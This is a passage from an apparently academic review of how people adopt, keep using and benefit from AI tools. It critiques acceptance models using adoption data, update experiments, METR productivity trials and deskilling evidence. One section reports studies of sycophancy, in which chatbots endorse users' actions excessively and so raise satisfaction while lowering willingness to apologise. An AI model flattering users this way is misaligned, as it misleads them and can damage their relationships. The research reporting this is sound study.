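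Early adopters may also have differed from later ones from the start. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that its early users were highly technical and that its most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid occupations. The report's survey of about 9,700 users, which was linked to their activity, excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. This cutoff makes sense for describing how people use Claude, but it excludes many people who were losing interest.

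To tell whether long-term users are more successful because they learned or because less successful users quit, researchers could look back at each person's first month. If the people who stayed were already more successful then, at least part of their advantage existed before they gained any experience. If they began at the same level as those who left and then pulled ahead, they probably learned.

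Studies that follow individuals give some reason to doubt that people explore much on their own. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that users' habits persisted. It concludes that people may not discover more useful tasks without help. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that people also settle into ways of phrasing their requests. Users began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which fits the idea that habits depend on a stable setting, though the data can't establish the cause.

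### Who stops, and when

*Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) defines discontinuance as stopping, suspending or reducing the use of something one has already adopted, or intending to do so. It differs from non-adoption because the person has experience to judge by. Someone learning English with a chatbot in her spare time can stop without telling anyone, since no teacher or exam requires her to continue.

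In a survey of the British public, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that 92.7 percent of respondents had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Of these users, 73 percent used one at least weekly, while 7.7 percent had done so only once or twice. Most of that last group had probably given up or never seen a reason to return. Some may have just started, but only 1.5 percent of the weekly users described themselves as recent starters.

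Records from a hospital system show the timing more precisely. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) followed a tool that searches and summarises patients' records. The table shows how many users were active again in later months.

| Months after first use | Users who could be followed | Still using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 753 | 59.8% |
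| 2 | 661 | 54.3% |
| 3 | 571 | 47.5% |
| 6 | 342 | 45.9% |

Most of the losses came early, and the share changed little between the third and sixth months. But the rows cover different people, because only the earliest users had reached six months. If they were keener than those who came later, that difference explains part of the levelling off.

A bigger limitation is that these figures leave out users from the main launch. The study covered 2,475 users whose first month was complete, and 1,722 of them started in July, when the whole hospital system got access. Subtracting them leaves exactly the 753 in the first row, so the retention rates describe people who started using the tool before its general release. Many of the July users may have opened it once out of curiosity, and their retention could be much lower.

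Explaining why people stop using a tool is harder than counting how many do. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used a *survival model*, which estimates how different factors change the risk of stopping at any given time. Students who used ChatGPT to write code were much less likely to stop. More surprisingly, students who received unintended or inconsistent answers were also much less likely to stop, with a hazard ratio of 0.01, which taken literally means a hundredth of the risk.

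The paper suggests that problems can lead students to use the tool more, as they rephrase a request and try again. That may happen, but the effect is suspiciously large. A student who leaves after ten messages has had little chance to see an inconsistent answer, while one who sends a thousand will almost certainly see several. If the analysis counts errors over a student's whole record, students who stay longer will have more errors, and errors will appear to make students less likely to leave.

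Some people keep using a technology but stop paying attention to its output. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026) found this among patients with diabetes, who kept wearing their devices and collecting data but questioned or interpreted the results much less often. Usage records would show no change. Similarly, an employee might keep generating a weekly report with an AI assistant but stop reading it.

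### Use that continues without approval

People can also keep using a tool they don't particularly like. One reason is *inertia*, which means staying with the current tool even though a better one may be available. Polites and Karahanna (2013) note in *Embeddedness of IS Habits* that firms often introduce a new system to replace only part of an old one, so employees bring habits from the old system. Those habits can slow the switch to the new system at first and, once people have switched, make them slower to replace it with a later one.

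*Switching costs* have a similar result but work through deliberate choice, as with the consultant who stays with one chatbot because of her saved prompts and project files. If asked whether she intends to continue, she'll say yes, and UTAUT will correctly predict her use. But it will explain that use wrongly, because none of its four beliefs covers the effort of leaving. An easy way to transfer her files could end years of apparently loyal use.

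Employers can also require use. Wang and Hsieh (2006) describe adoption in organisations as a decision in two stages, first by the firm and then by its employees. When the firm makes a system compulsory, employees have little choice about whether to use it. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI effectively was now a fundamental expectation of everyone there, and that performance reviews would include questions about it. The memo does not show how staff responded.

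Suppose a firm requires all employees to use an AI assistant at least five times a week, and four of them would otherwise use it at very different rates.

| | Sessions she would choose | Sessions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0 | 5 |
| Elif | 2 | 5 |
| Farah | 5 | 5 |
| Grace | 8 | 8 |

The four average 5.75 recorded sessions but would have chosen an average of 3.75. Only Grace's figure clearly shows that she wants the tool. Dana and Farah look the same in the records, although Dana would drop the tool tomorrow and Farah is happy with it. If the firm rewards high counts, even Grace's figure may not show that she wants the tool, because she may be sending prompts she doesn't need.

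Asking about intention doesn't solve the problem. Dana intends to use the assistant next month because she wants to keep her job, and she will use it. This may partly explain why intention predicted use about as well for compulsory systems as for voluntary ones in the 2003 study. *A Multidimensional Commitment Model of Volitional Systems Adoption and Usage Behavior* (Malhotra and Galletta, 2005) distinguishes between complying with other people's wishes and being committed to using a system oneself, but UTAUT's intention scale doesn't separate the two.

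A firm that wants to know whether employees accept a compulsory tool has to look at the use that is still voluntary. Employees may use the tool more than required when nobody is counting, or for tasks the rule doesn't mention. The clearest evidence would come from lifting the requirement for a few randomly chosen teams and recording their use over the following months. An immediate fall would suggest that employees had only been complying. If use held up, the firm would still need to ask them why, because five compulsory sessions a week can also form a habit.

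## When the AI tool changes, makes errors or acts for the user

Habits depend on a tool staying much the same, and AI tools seldom do. UTAUT's survey statements all refer to "the system", as if it were one fixed object that an employee operates. That fairly described bookkeeping software in 2003. But someone who has paid for the same chat assistant since 2024 has used several models under one name. She has seen it make mistakes, and she may now give it a task and let it work unsupervised for an afternoon.

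### Updates that arrive during use

Fleischmann, Amirpur and colleagues (2016), in *The role of software updates in information systems continuance*, tested whether updates affect people's intention to keep using a program. They built a simple word processor and gave 132 people, nearly all of them students at a German university, 20 minutes to format a text. Everyone started with one formatting feature, and the researchers randomly divided them into five groups. Two groups received three more features, either all together after ten minutes or one at a time after five, ten and fifteen. Two others received notices of security, speed and stability improvements on the same schedules, although the program had not changed. The last group received neither features nor notices. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

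| Group | Better than expected | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Intention to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.14 | 3.60 | 3.72 | 5.26 |
| Three features at once | 4.38 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.88 |
| Three features, one at a time | 4.85 | 5.06 | 5.51 | 6.40 |
| One notice of fixes | 3.30 | 3.73 | 2.92 | 5.14 |
| Three notices of fixes | 3.27 | 3.80 | 3.50 | 5.80 |

The new features raised all four ratings, as the ECM would predict if people found them a pleasant surprise. But the groups with feature updates ended with four features and the group without updates had only one, so some of the difference may be simply because people prefer a better program.

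Comparing the two feature groups is fairer, since both ended with the same four features. Getting them one at a time raised intention by another 0.52 points, but with 27 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The results for the empty notices are also a reason for caution, because three of them produced almost as much intention (5.80) as a real update with three features (5.88).

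*The Role of Cognitive Biases for Users' Decision-Making in IS Usage Contexts* (Amirpur, 2017), a thesis that reprints this experiment, also reports a companion experiment with 85 people that avoids the problem. Its no-update group had all four features from the start, so they had the better tool for the whole 20 minutes. Yet their intention to continue averaged 5.66, compared with 6.17 among people who received some of the features in a single update. People who received them in three updates averaged 5.91, which was not clearly better than no update. The two experiments therefore support different conclusions about whether frequent updates are a good idea, but in both, an update with new features was associated with a higher intention to continue.

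A larger online experiment by Franzmann supports that more general finding. Among 225 people playing a digital game, a working update raised enjoyment, satisfaction and the intention to continue, while an update notice without any actual change did not.

UTAUT can explain part of an update's effect through performance expectancy, because new features make a program more useful and people who notice this plan to use it more. Usefulness rose by 1.46 points in the group that got its features one at a time. Fleischmann and colleagues estimated that routes that include usefulness accounted for about 0.20 points of the 1.14-point rise in intention, while 0.71 points came directly from the pleasant surprise. Neither UTAUT nor the ECM has this direct path, though adding it would also have improved the model of the Indian students' intentions to keep using ChatGPT.

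That breakdown is rough. The researchers randomised the updates but not people's surprise or their opinion of the program's usefulness, and they measured both on the same form as intention. The estimate of 0.71 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.89.

The companion experiment is harder to explain with UTAUT. Everyone ended with the same features, and perceived usefulness differed by only a quarter of a point between the single-update and no-update groups. In the first 2003 study, intention rose by 0.59 points for each point of performance expectancy. At that rate, the difference in usefulness would account for 0.15 of the 0.51-point gap in intention. The rest may be due to chance or to the surprise itself, which UTAUT doesn't measure.

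### Updates that take something away

Fleischmann, Grupp and colleagues (2015), in *Gains and Losses in Functionality*, asked 178 people to read about Tom, a fictional student who spends eight weeks writing a term paper with classmates in a shared word processor. In one version, an update adds a spelling and grammar checker after four weeks. In another, an update removes the checker because the vendor's licence for it has expired. In the third, Tom has the checker throughout. Participants rated whether Tom would want to use the program again.

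Losing the checker greatly lowered participants' ratings. Gaining it halfway through raised ratings above those for having it all along, but only among participants who knew less about word processors. Those who knew more gave lower ratings when they got the checker late. The researchers had predicted this because they expected experts to recognise the checker as a common feature and suspect the vendor of holding it back.

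None of the stories described a program that never had a checker, so the experiment can't separate the annoyance of losing a feature from the drawback of not having it. Participants were also guessing what Tom would do, which is easier than giving up a program of their own.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the standard model until then, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

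Eight months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a campaign to save it, called Keep4o, was still going, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). Users complained in an online question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that newer models had become dumber. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the model, while keeping its training data and methods private. The same campaigner had just used GPT-4o for a live video conversation and wrote that understanding people in real time mattered far more than benchmark scores.

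Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the end date for that access. Later models have had a similar reception. In November, Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

Protests don't show how many users minded the change, because people who preferred the new model had no reason to campaign. A change of model also makes acceptance surveys harder to interpret. If a firm surveys its staff about "ChatGPT" in July and September 2025 and finds that their ratings have fallen, it can't tell whether they changed their minds about the same tool or judged a different one. If the firm controls which model its staff use, it could find out by switching a randomly chosen half to the new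 model a month before the rest and comparing the two groups' ratings during that month.

Performance expectancy can explain much of the reaction. Someone who used GPT-4o for conversation may find its successor less useful for that, and UTAUT2's hedonic motivation would cover the loss of enjoyment. Neither variable distinguishes disliking the new model from resenting the removal of the old one. UTAUT also treats continued use as the user's decision. A subscriber could intend to use GPT-4o in March 2026 and still be unable to use it in ChatGPT because OpenAI had removed it. This is a change in facilitating conditions, but no survey of her beliefs in January would have predicted it.

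### When people see a mistake

A user's opinion of a tool can also change without any update, when she sees it make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react. A statistical model and a person made forecasts, for example of how well MBA students would do. Participants saw the model's forecasts, the person's, both or neither, then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's.

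Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. Choosing the worse forecaster cost participants money, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found nearly the opposite. When people made numerical estimates, such as forecasting a song's popularity, they followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts followed the algorithm less than other people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

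The two sets of results may describe the same person before and after she sees a tool make mistakes, since Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make any. An employee might at first trust an AI assistant more than a colleague and later trust it less, even if the assistant is right more often. The type of task also matters. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people choosing books, films and jokes relied on friends more than on recommendation software.

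Most participants in the 2015 experiments could not adjust the algorithm's forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Users can nearly always edit a chatbot's draft or ask for another one, so aversion to chatbots may be milder than aversion to a formula whose answer people have to accept or reject whole.

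Mistakes in text can also go unnoticed, which would keep trust too high. The outcome shows whether a forecast was right, but nobody may ever check a summary against the original document. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of its summaries, and an analyst checks one summary in five. Out of 50 summaries, five contain a mistake, and on average she will find one of them. If she counts that mistake against all 50 summaries rather than the ten she checked, she will think the error rate is 2 percent instead of 10 percent.

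Users who see an AI tool make a mistake can end up trusting it too little, and users who miss its mistakes can keep trusting it too much. Some developers told Stack Overflow in 2026 that they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, which is a sensible way to avoid both problems.

The defender's reply works better for errors than for updates. Participants who saw the model's mistakes became less confident in it and then avoided it, which is the order UTAUT predicts if confidence counts as a form of performance expectancy. Venkatesh's 2021 plan also lists errors among the obstacles to adopting AI. But UTAUT doesn't specify how much a given mistake should lower the belief, so it can't explain why people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake. Its survey statements also cover only the system, while the participants were choosing between the model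 and a human forecaster, so their choice depended on how the two compared. An employee may think an assistant fairly useful and still prefer to ask a colleague, and her usefulness score won't show that preference.

### Why one usefulness score tells so little

AI models are much better at some tasks than at others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares their performance with that of skilled people. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models usually matched or beat the people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of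 the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely reason for the gap is that developers improve models partly by rewarding correct answers in training, which is easiest when software can check the answer. Software can quickly check whether a program runs, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

UTAUT's performance expectancy scale combines all this into one number. In the invented example below, two analysts rate an assistant on each of their tasks. Each analyst's overall score is the average of those ratings, weighted by the time spent on each task.

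| | First task | Second task | Overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Cleaning data: 7 (60% of her time) | Choosing suppliers: 2 (40%) | 5.0 |
| Omar | Writing reports: 5 (50% of his time) | Answering emails: 5 (50%) | 5.0 |

UTAUT predicts the same intention for Nadia and Omar if they are otherwise alike. But Nadia will probably use the assistant for all of her data cleaning and none of her supplier choices, while Omar may use it for some of each. If a reorganisation cuts data cleaning to 20 percent of Nadia's time, her overall score will fall to 3.0 (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2). A researcher would conclude that she had become disappointed with the assistant, although her opinion of it hasn't changed for either task.

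Experience won't necessarily teach users which tasks they shouldn't give an AI tool. If the assistant gets a total wrong, the accounts won't balance and Nadia will notice within the hour. If it recommends a mediocre supplier, she may never learn that another would have been better. She will therefore notice most of its mistakes in data cleaning, which it does well, but few of its mistakes in choosing suppliers, which it does poorly.

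A defender of UTAUT could keep the theory and ask about performance expectancy separately for each task, as researchers could for features of office software. This would fix the averaging problem in the table, but it would still measure what Nadia believes about her supplier choices, and she has had the least chance to correct those beliefs.

### Delegating instead of using

When an AI tool is updated or makes errors, the user still operates it, but an AI agent takes over that work. Baird and Maruping, in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021), argue that research on use has treated software as a passive tool that can't initiate action or take responsibility for a result. They propose replacing "use" with *delegation*, in which one party hands another the rights and responsibilities for a task.

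Baird and Maruping treat both the person and the software as agents, each with resources and abilities, preferences about outcomes, and a role. They divide delegation into three activities. *Appraisal* means judging whether the other party is suited to the task, *distribution* means deciding who gets which rights and responsibilities, and *coordination* means managing the work once it has started. A manager planning a trip, for example, might judge that a software agent can compare flights, let it book anything under €400, and ask to see the itinerary before it pays.

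Delegation can also go from the software to the person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for August describe tasks that ChatGPT starts by itself when a Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel. ChatGPT pauses actions that need approval until the user has reviewed them. This returns part of the task to the user, who is then responding to the software's request, whereas in UTAUT the user always starts the interaction.

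The framework organises research, so it doesn't predict how much anyone will delegate. Svensson and Keller, in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, have since applied it to tools built on GPT models. The framework's main advantage over UTAUT is that it separates decisions that the word "use" covers. For example, two managers may run the same agent equally often, but one lets it spend money while the other only lets it make suggestions.

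### What logged minutes miss

Logged time was the best measure of use in the 2003 study, but it is a poor measure when an agent works alone. Suppose that in March an accountant, Ines, spends an hour and a half asking a chat assistant questions and reconciles one supplier's account. By November she has an agent, and she spends six minutes writing instructions, leaves it to work for four hours, and checks the results for 20 minutes.

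| | March | November |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes Ines spends with the tool | 90 | 26 |
| Minutes the tool works without her | 0 | 240 |
| Accounts reconciled | 1 | 12 |

A system with the automatic log-out of the 2003 systems would record at most 41 minutes for November, made up of her own 26 minutes and the 15 before it logged her out. By this measure, her use has fallen by more than half since March. A log that included the agent's working time would record 266 minutes, almost three times the March figure. This measure is also flawed because it would rise if the agent got stuck and fall if a faster model did the same work in half the time.

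With scheduled tasks, usage records could show continued use without any intention to continue. If Ines tells ChatGPT to summarise every message from a certain client, it will keep doing so on days when she doesn't open it. She may forget about the task, and the records will still show steady use. A person has to act to keep using ordinary software, whereas a scheduled task continues until someone cancels it.

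Agents can now take on long tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment and colleagues report that it was about one hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks with checkable answers. It has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

Agents may perform worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

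Delegating a task to an AI agent that succeeds half the time can still be worthwhile, depending on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task would take Ines 8 hours. Instructing an agent takes half an hour, and checking its work takes an hour and a half. If the agent fails, she does the whole task herself. Delegating therefore takes her 2 hours when the agent succeeds and 10 when it fails, for an average of 6.

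expected time = 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours

Delegating saves her two hours on average. But if checking takes 5 hours, the expected time is 0.5 + 5 + 4 = 9.5 hours, and she would do better to do the task herself from the start. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but the success rate at which delegating breaks even rises from 25 percent to about 69 percent.

A defender of UTAUT would say that this calculation is just performance expectancy. Ines delegates when she expects the agent to help her do her job, and her effort expectancy can include the hours of checking. Facilitating conditions would cover whether her firm gives the agent access to its accounts. This explains well who will try an agent, and there is no reason to expect it to fail just because the tool works on its own.

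UTAUT predicts an amount of use, which leaves out what Ines does after deciding to delegate. The choices that matter to her and her firm are which tasks she hands over, what she lets the agent do without asking and how much of its work she checks. Researchers could record these choices instead of minutes of use and see how well the four beliefs predict them. The 2003 equations don't imply that a belief that increases delegation should also increase checking, and a person who expects a great deal from an agent may well check it less. Venkatesh's own plan for research on AI tools doesn't address this question, because it covers only tools that give advice.

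## Whether continued use and satisfaction mean benefit

Delegating saves Ines two hours only if she has correctly judged the agent's success rate and how long checking takes. If she is wrong, she may lose time on most tasks and keep delegating anyway. Either way, she would count as a success in UTAUT and the ECM, since neither includes the results of use.

An employer has more at stake than the price of the software. Suppose a firm pays €3,000 a month for an AI assistant, or €30 for each of its 100 employees. If they each work 150 hours a month and an hour costs the firm €40, their time costs €600,000. A tool that slowed them by 2 percent would waste about €12,000, four times the cost of the licences, and the usage log would look the same as if it had sped them up. Even a tool that speeds up work may not make a team more productive. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*,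 defines productivity in software development as the value produced divided by the money spent, since a team can quickly build something nobody needs. Economists face the same problem with national adoption rates, which count the people who use AI but not what they produce with it.

### Use that achieves its goal

In *From Use to Effective Use* (2013), Burton-Jones and Grange shifted the question from whether people use a system to whether that use achieves its goal. An earlier version of their theory, *Using Information Systems Effectively* (2008), linked effective use to how well people perform their tasks, a matter Davis had set aside in 1985.

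The theory assumes that an information system exists to represent some part of the world, as a stock system represents what is in a warehouse. Effective use has three parts, each depending on the one before. *Transparent interaction* means the user can reach the information without the screens or equipment getting in the way. *Representational fidelity* means the information they get matches the world. *Informed action* means they act on it in a way that serves their purpose.

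Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant for 100 summaries of supplier contracts. Of these, 95 are readable, 80 are both readable and accurate, and 60 also lead her to a sound decision. A log would show 100 uses, but only 60 were effective. UTAUT's effort expectancy covers much of what could keep her from getting a readable summary. The model's beliefs include how helpful she thinks the assistant is, but not whether its summaries are accurate.

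In UTAUT, checking a summary against the contract counts as extra effort, which should make the analyst less keen to use the assistant. Burton-Jones and Grange instead see such checking as one of the ways people learn to use a system well.

The theory fits less well when users don't need a faithful picture of anything, as with Wolf and Maier's interviewee, who asks ChatGPT for 20 ideas and discards 19. Users' goals can also conflict with their employers', for instance when a consultant wants to go home earlier and her firm wants more reports.

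### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Performance expectancy is largely a belief about one's own productivity, and people may judge that poorly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features.

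| | Effect of allowing AI | A task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| What developers expected | 24% less time | 46 minutes |
| What they estimated afterwards | 20% less time | 48 minutes |
| What the trial measured | 19% more time | 71 minutes |

The true slowdown could have been from 2 to 39 percent, but even 2 percent is far from the time saving that developers thought they had made.

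The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but were wrong about whether AI would shorten or lengthen them. Their forecasts correlated 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. A developer does each task only once, so she never sees how long it would have taken with AI if she worked without it, or the reverse. In screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some said the work took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

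After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that this was only because developers misjudged their speed, and think they were getting some value from the tool. Perhaps they preferred easier work to faster work. That would be a good reason to keep using it voluntarily, but it might not be a good enough reason for an employer who pays by the hour.

The 19 percent slowdown is now out of date as an estimate. It came from 16 developers who used models that newer ones have long surpassed and worked on large projects they knew extremely well. The slowdown also seemed worse on the tasks they knew best. The study is still useful as evidence that experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, even after many hours with it.

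Users aren't always wrong about whether an AI tool helps them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot took 56 percent less time. Participants correctly judged that it saved time but underestimated the gain, putting it at about 35 percent. A gain would have been hard to miss, because the effect was very large and the task was a single, self-contained exercise. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was also unlike most software work, and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

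### What is known about gains in 2026

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task times by 18 percent among the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4 percent among the 47 new ones, though both ranges of uncertainty include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers now refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some too. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

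Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four and make no difference to the other six. AI would save her 20 percent overall, but the experiment will find no saving if she withholds those four tasks. By the standards of an acceptance model, these developers are ideal users, yet their enthusiasm made it hard to measure how much AI was helping them. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

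Asking people for their own estimates avoids the refusals but again relies on their perception. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Both answers can be right. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard might matter so little to her project that she would not have built it without AI.

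Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

Some newer study designs avoid self-reports without asking anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up is relative to an older AI model, so the gain over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 already helped.

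METR has also looked at results across a whole company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

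Counts of activity give much bigger numbers. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that this implies researchers get more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree. Elsewhere, more code hasn't always meant more finished work. O'Reilly cites an analysis by the software company CircleCI of 28 million automated build-and-test runs. The number of runs rose 59 percent, while the median team got 7 percent less through to its main branch, the shared version of its code. The two figures may describe different teams, since a few very active ones could account for most of the growth.

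Developers today are very probably faster with AI than without it, in some places about twice as fast. Logs of how much they use AI or how much code they produce would not have established this.

### Answers that please

Users can seldom test personal advice the way a developer can test code by running it, so they may rate a chatbot by how its answers make them feel. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

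They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose model endorsed their actions rated the quality of its answers about half a point higher and their likelihood of returning to it 0.6 points higher. They were also one point more certain that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

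Willingness to return is what the ECM calls continuance intention. The model would fit these users well, because they were pleased with the chatbot, thought it was good and planned to come back. But they had also become less willing to make up with a friend, which the model doesn't measure.

It is harder to say whether they were worse off. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so greater confidence took them further from what most people thought. In the live chats, nobody knew who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

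In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral version, and followed people for longer. Over three weeks, 1,364 participants talked about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. Those with the flattering AI felt more understood by it than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Yet they were slightly less satisfied with their social life away from the chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling understood so easily by a chatbot raises the standard by which users judge their friends.

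A gap of 0.19 points is small, and three weeks is short compared with years of use, but the difference is in the opposite direction from satisfaction with the tool. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who preferred the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity. Comfort is arguably a benefit that people are entitled to choose. In effective use theory, whether flattery is beneficial depends on the user's goal, so it helps someone who wants comfort but not someone who wants to know whether she should apologise.

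### Heavy use and dependence

Heavy use of a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean that the user benefits. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 a day each. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the chatbot and different kinds of conversation. The trial's measures included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways.

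This result shows that heavy use is a poor indicator of wellbeing, whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people talk to them more. We can't tell which from this study, because participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot but chose how much to use it.

Acceptance scales can record dependence as success. UTAUT2's habit scale includes the statement "I am addicted to using mobile Internet" and another that the respondent must use it. If a researcher replaced "mobile Internet" with a chatbot's name, a dependent user would get a high habit score, and the model would correctly predict that she would keep using the chatbot.

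### What happens to skill

A tool can also help with today's work while leaving its user less able to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, when doctors used it for only some patients.

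| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a fall of six percentage points in unaided detection matters. Doctors may have come to rely on the AI to spot adenomas, but the two periods also involved different patients, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The much heavier workload alone might have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. The last row of the table gives some further reason to doubt that reliance on AI caused the fall, because detection *with* AI was also lower than it had been before anyone had the tool. Reliance could still explain both results if doctors had become less careful in the assisted examinations too. To separate these explanations, researchers would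 have to randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for some months and then compare how well both groups do without it.

Loss of skill would also distort measurements of productivity. Becker and colleagues mention this as a possible reason very experienced users of an AI tool might appear to gain more from it. Suppose a programmer needed an hour for a job before she had AI. After two years of using it, she still needs an hour with it, but 75 minutes without it. A trial would find that AI saves her 20 percent of her time, though she is no faster than she was at the start. Because she has become slower without the tool, she would have a sound reason to keep using it and would score high on performance expectancy.

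### Time saved, pay and jobs

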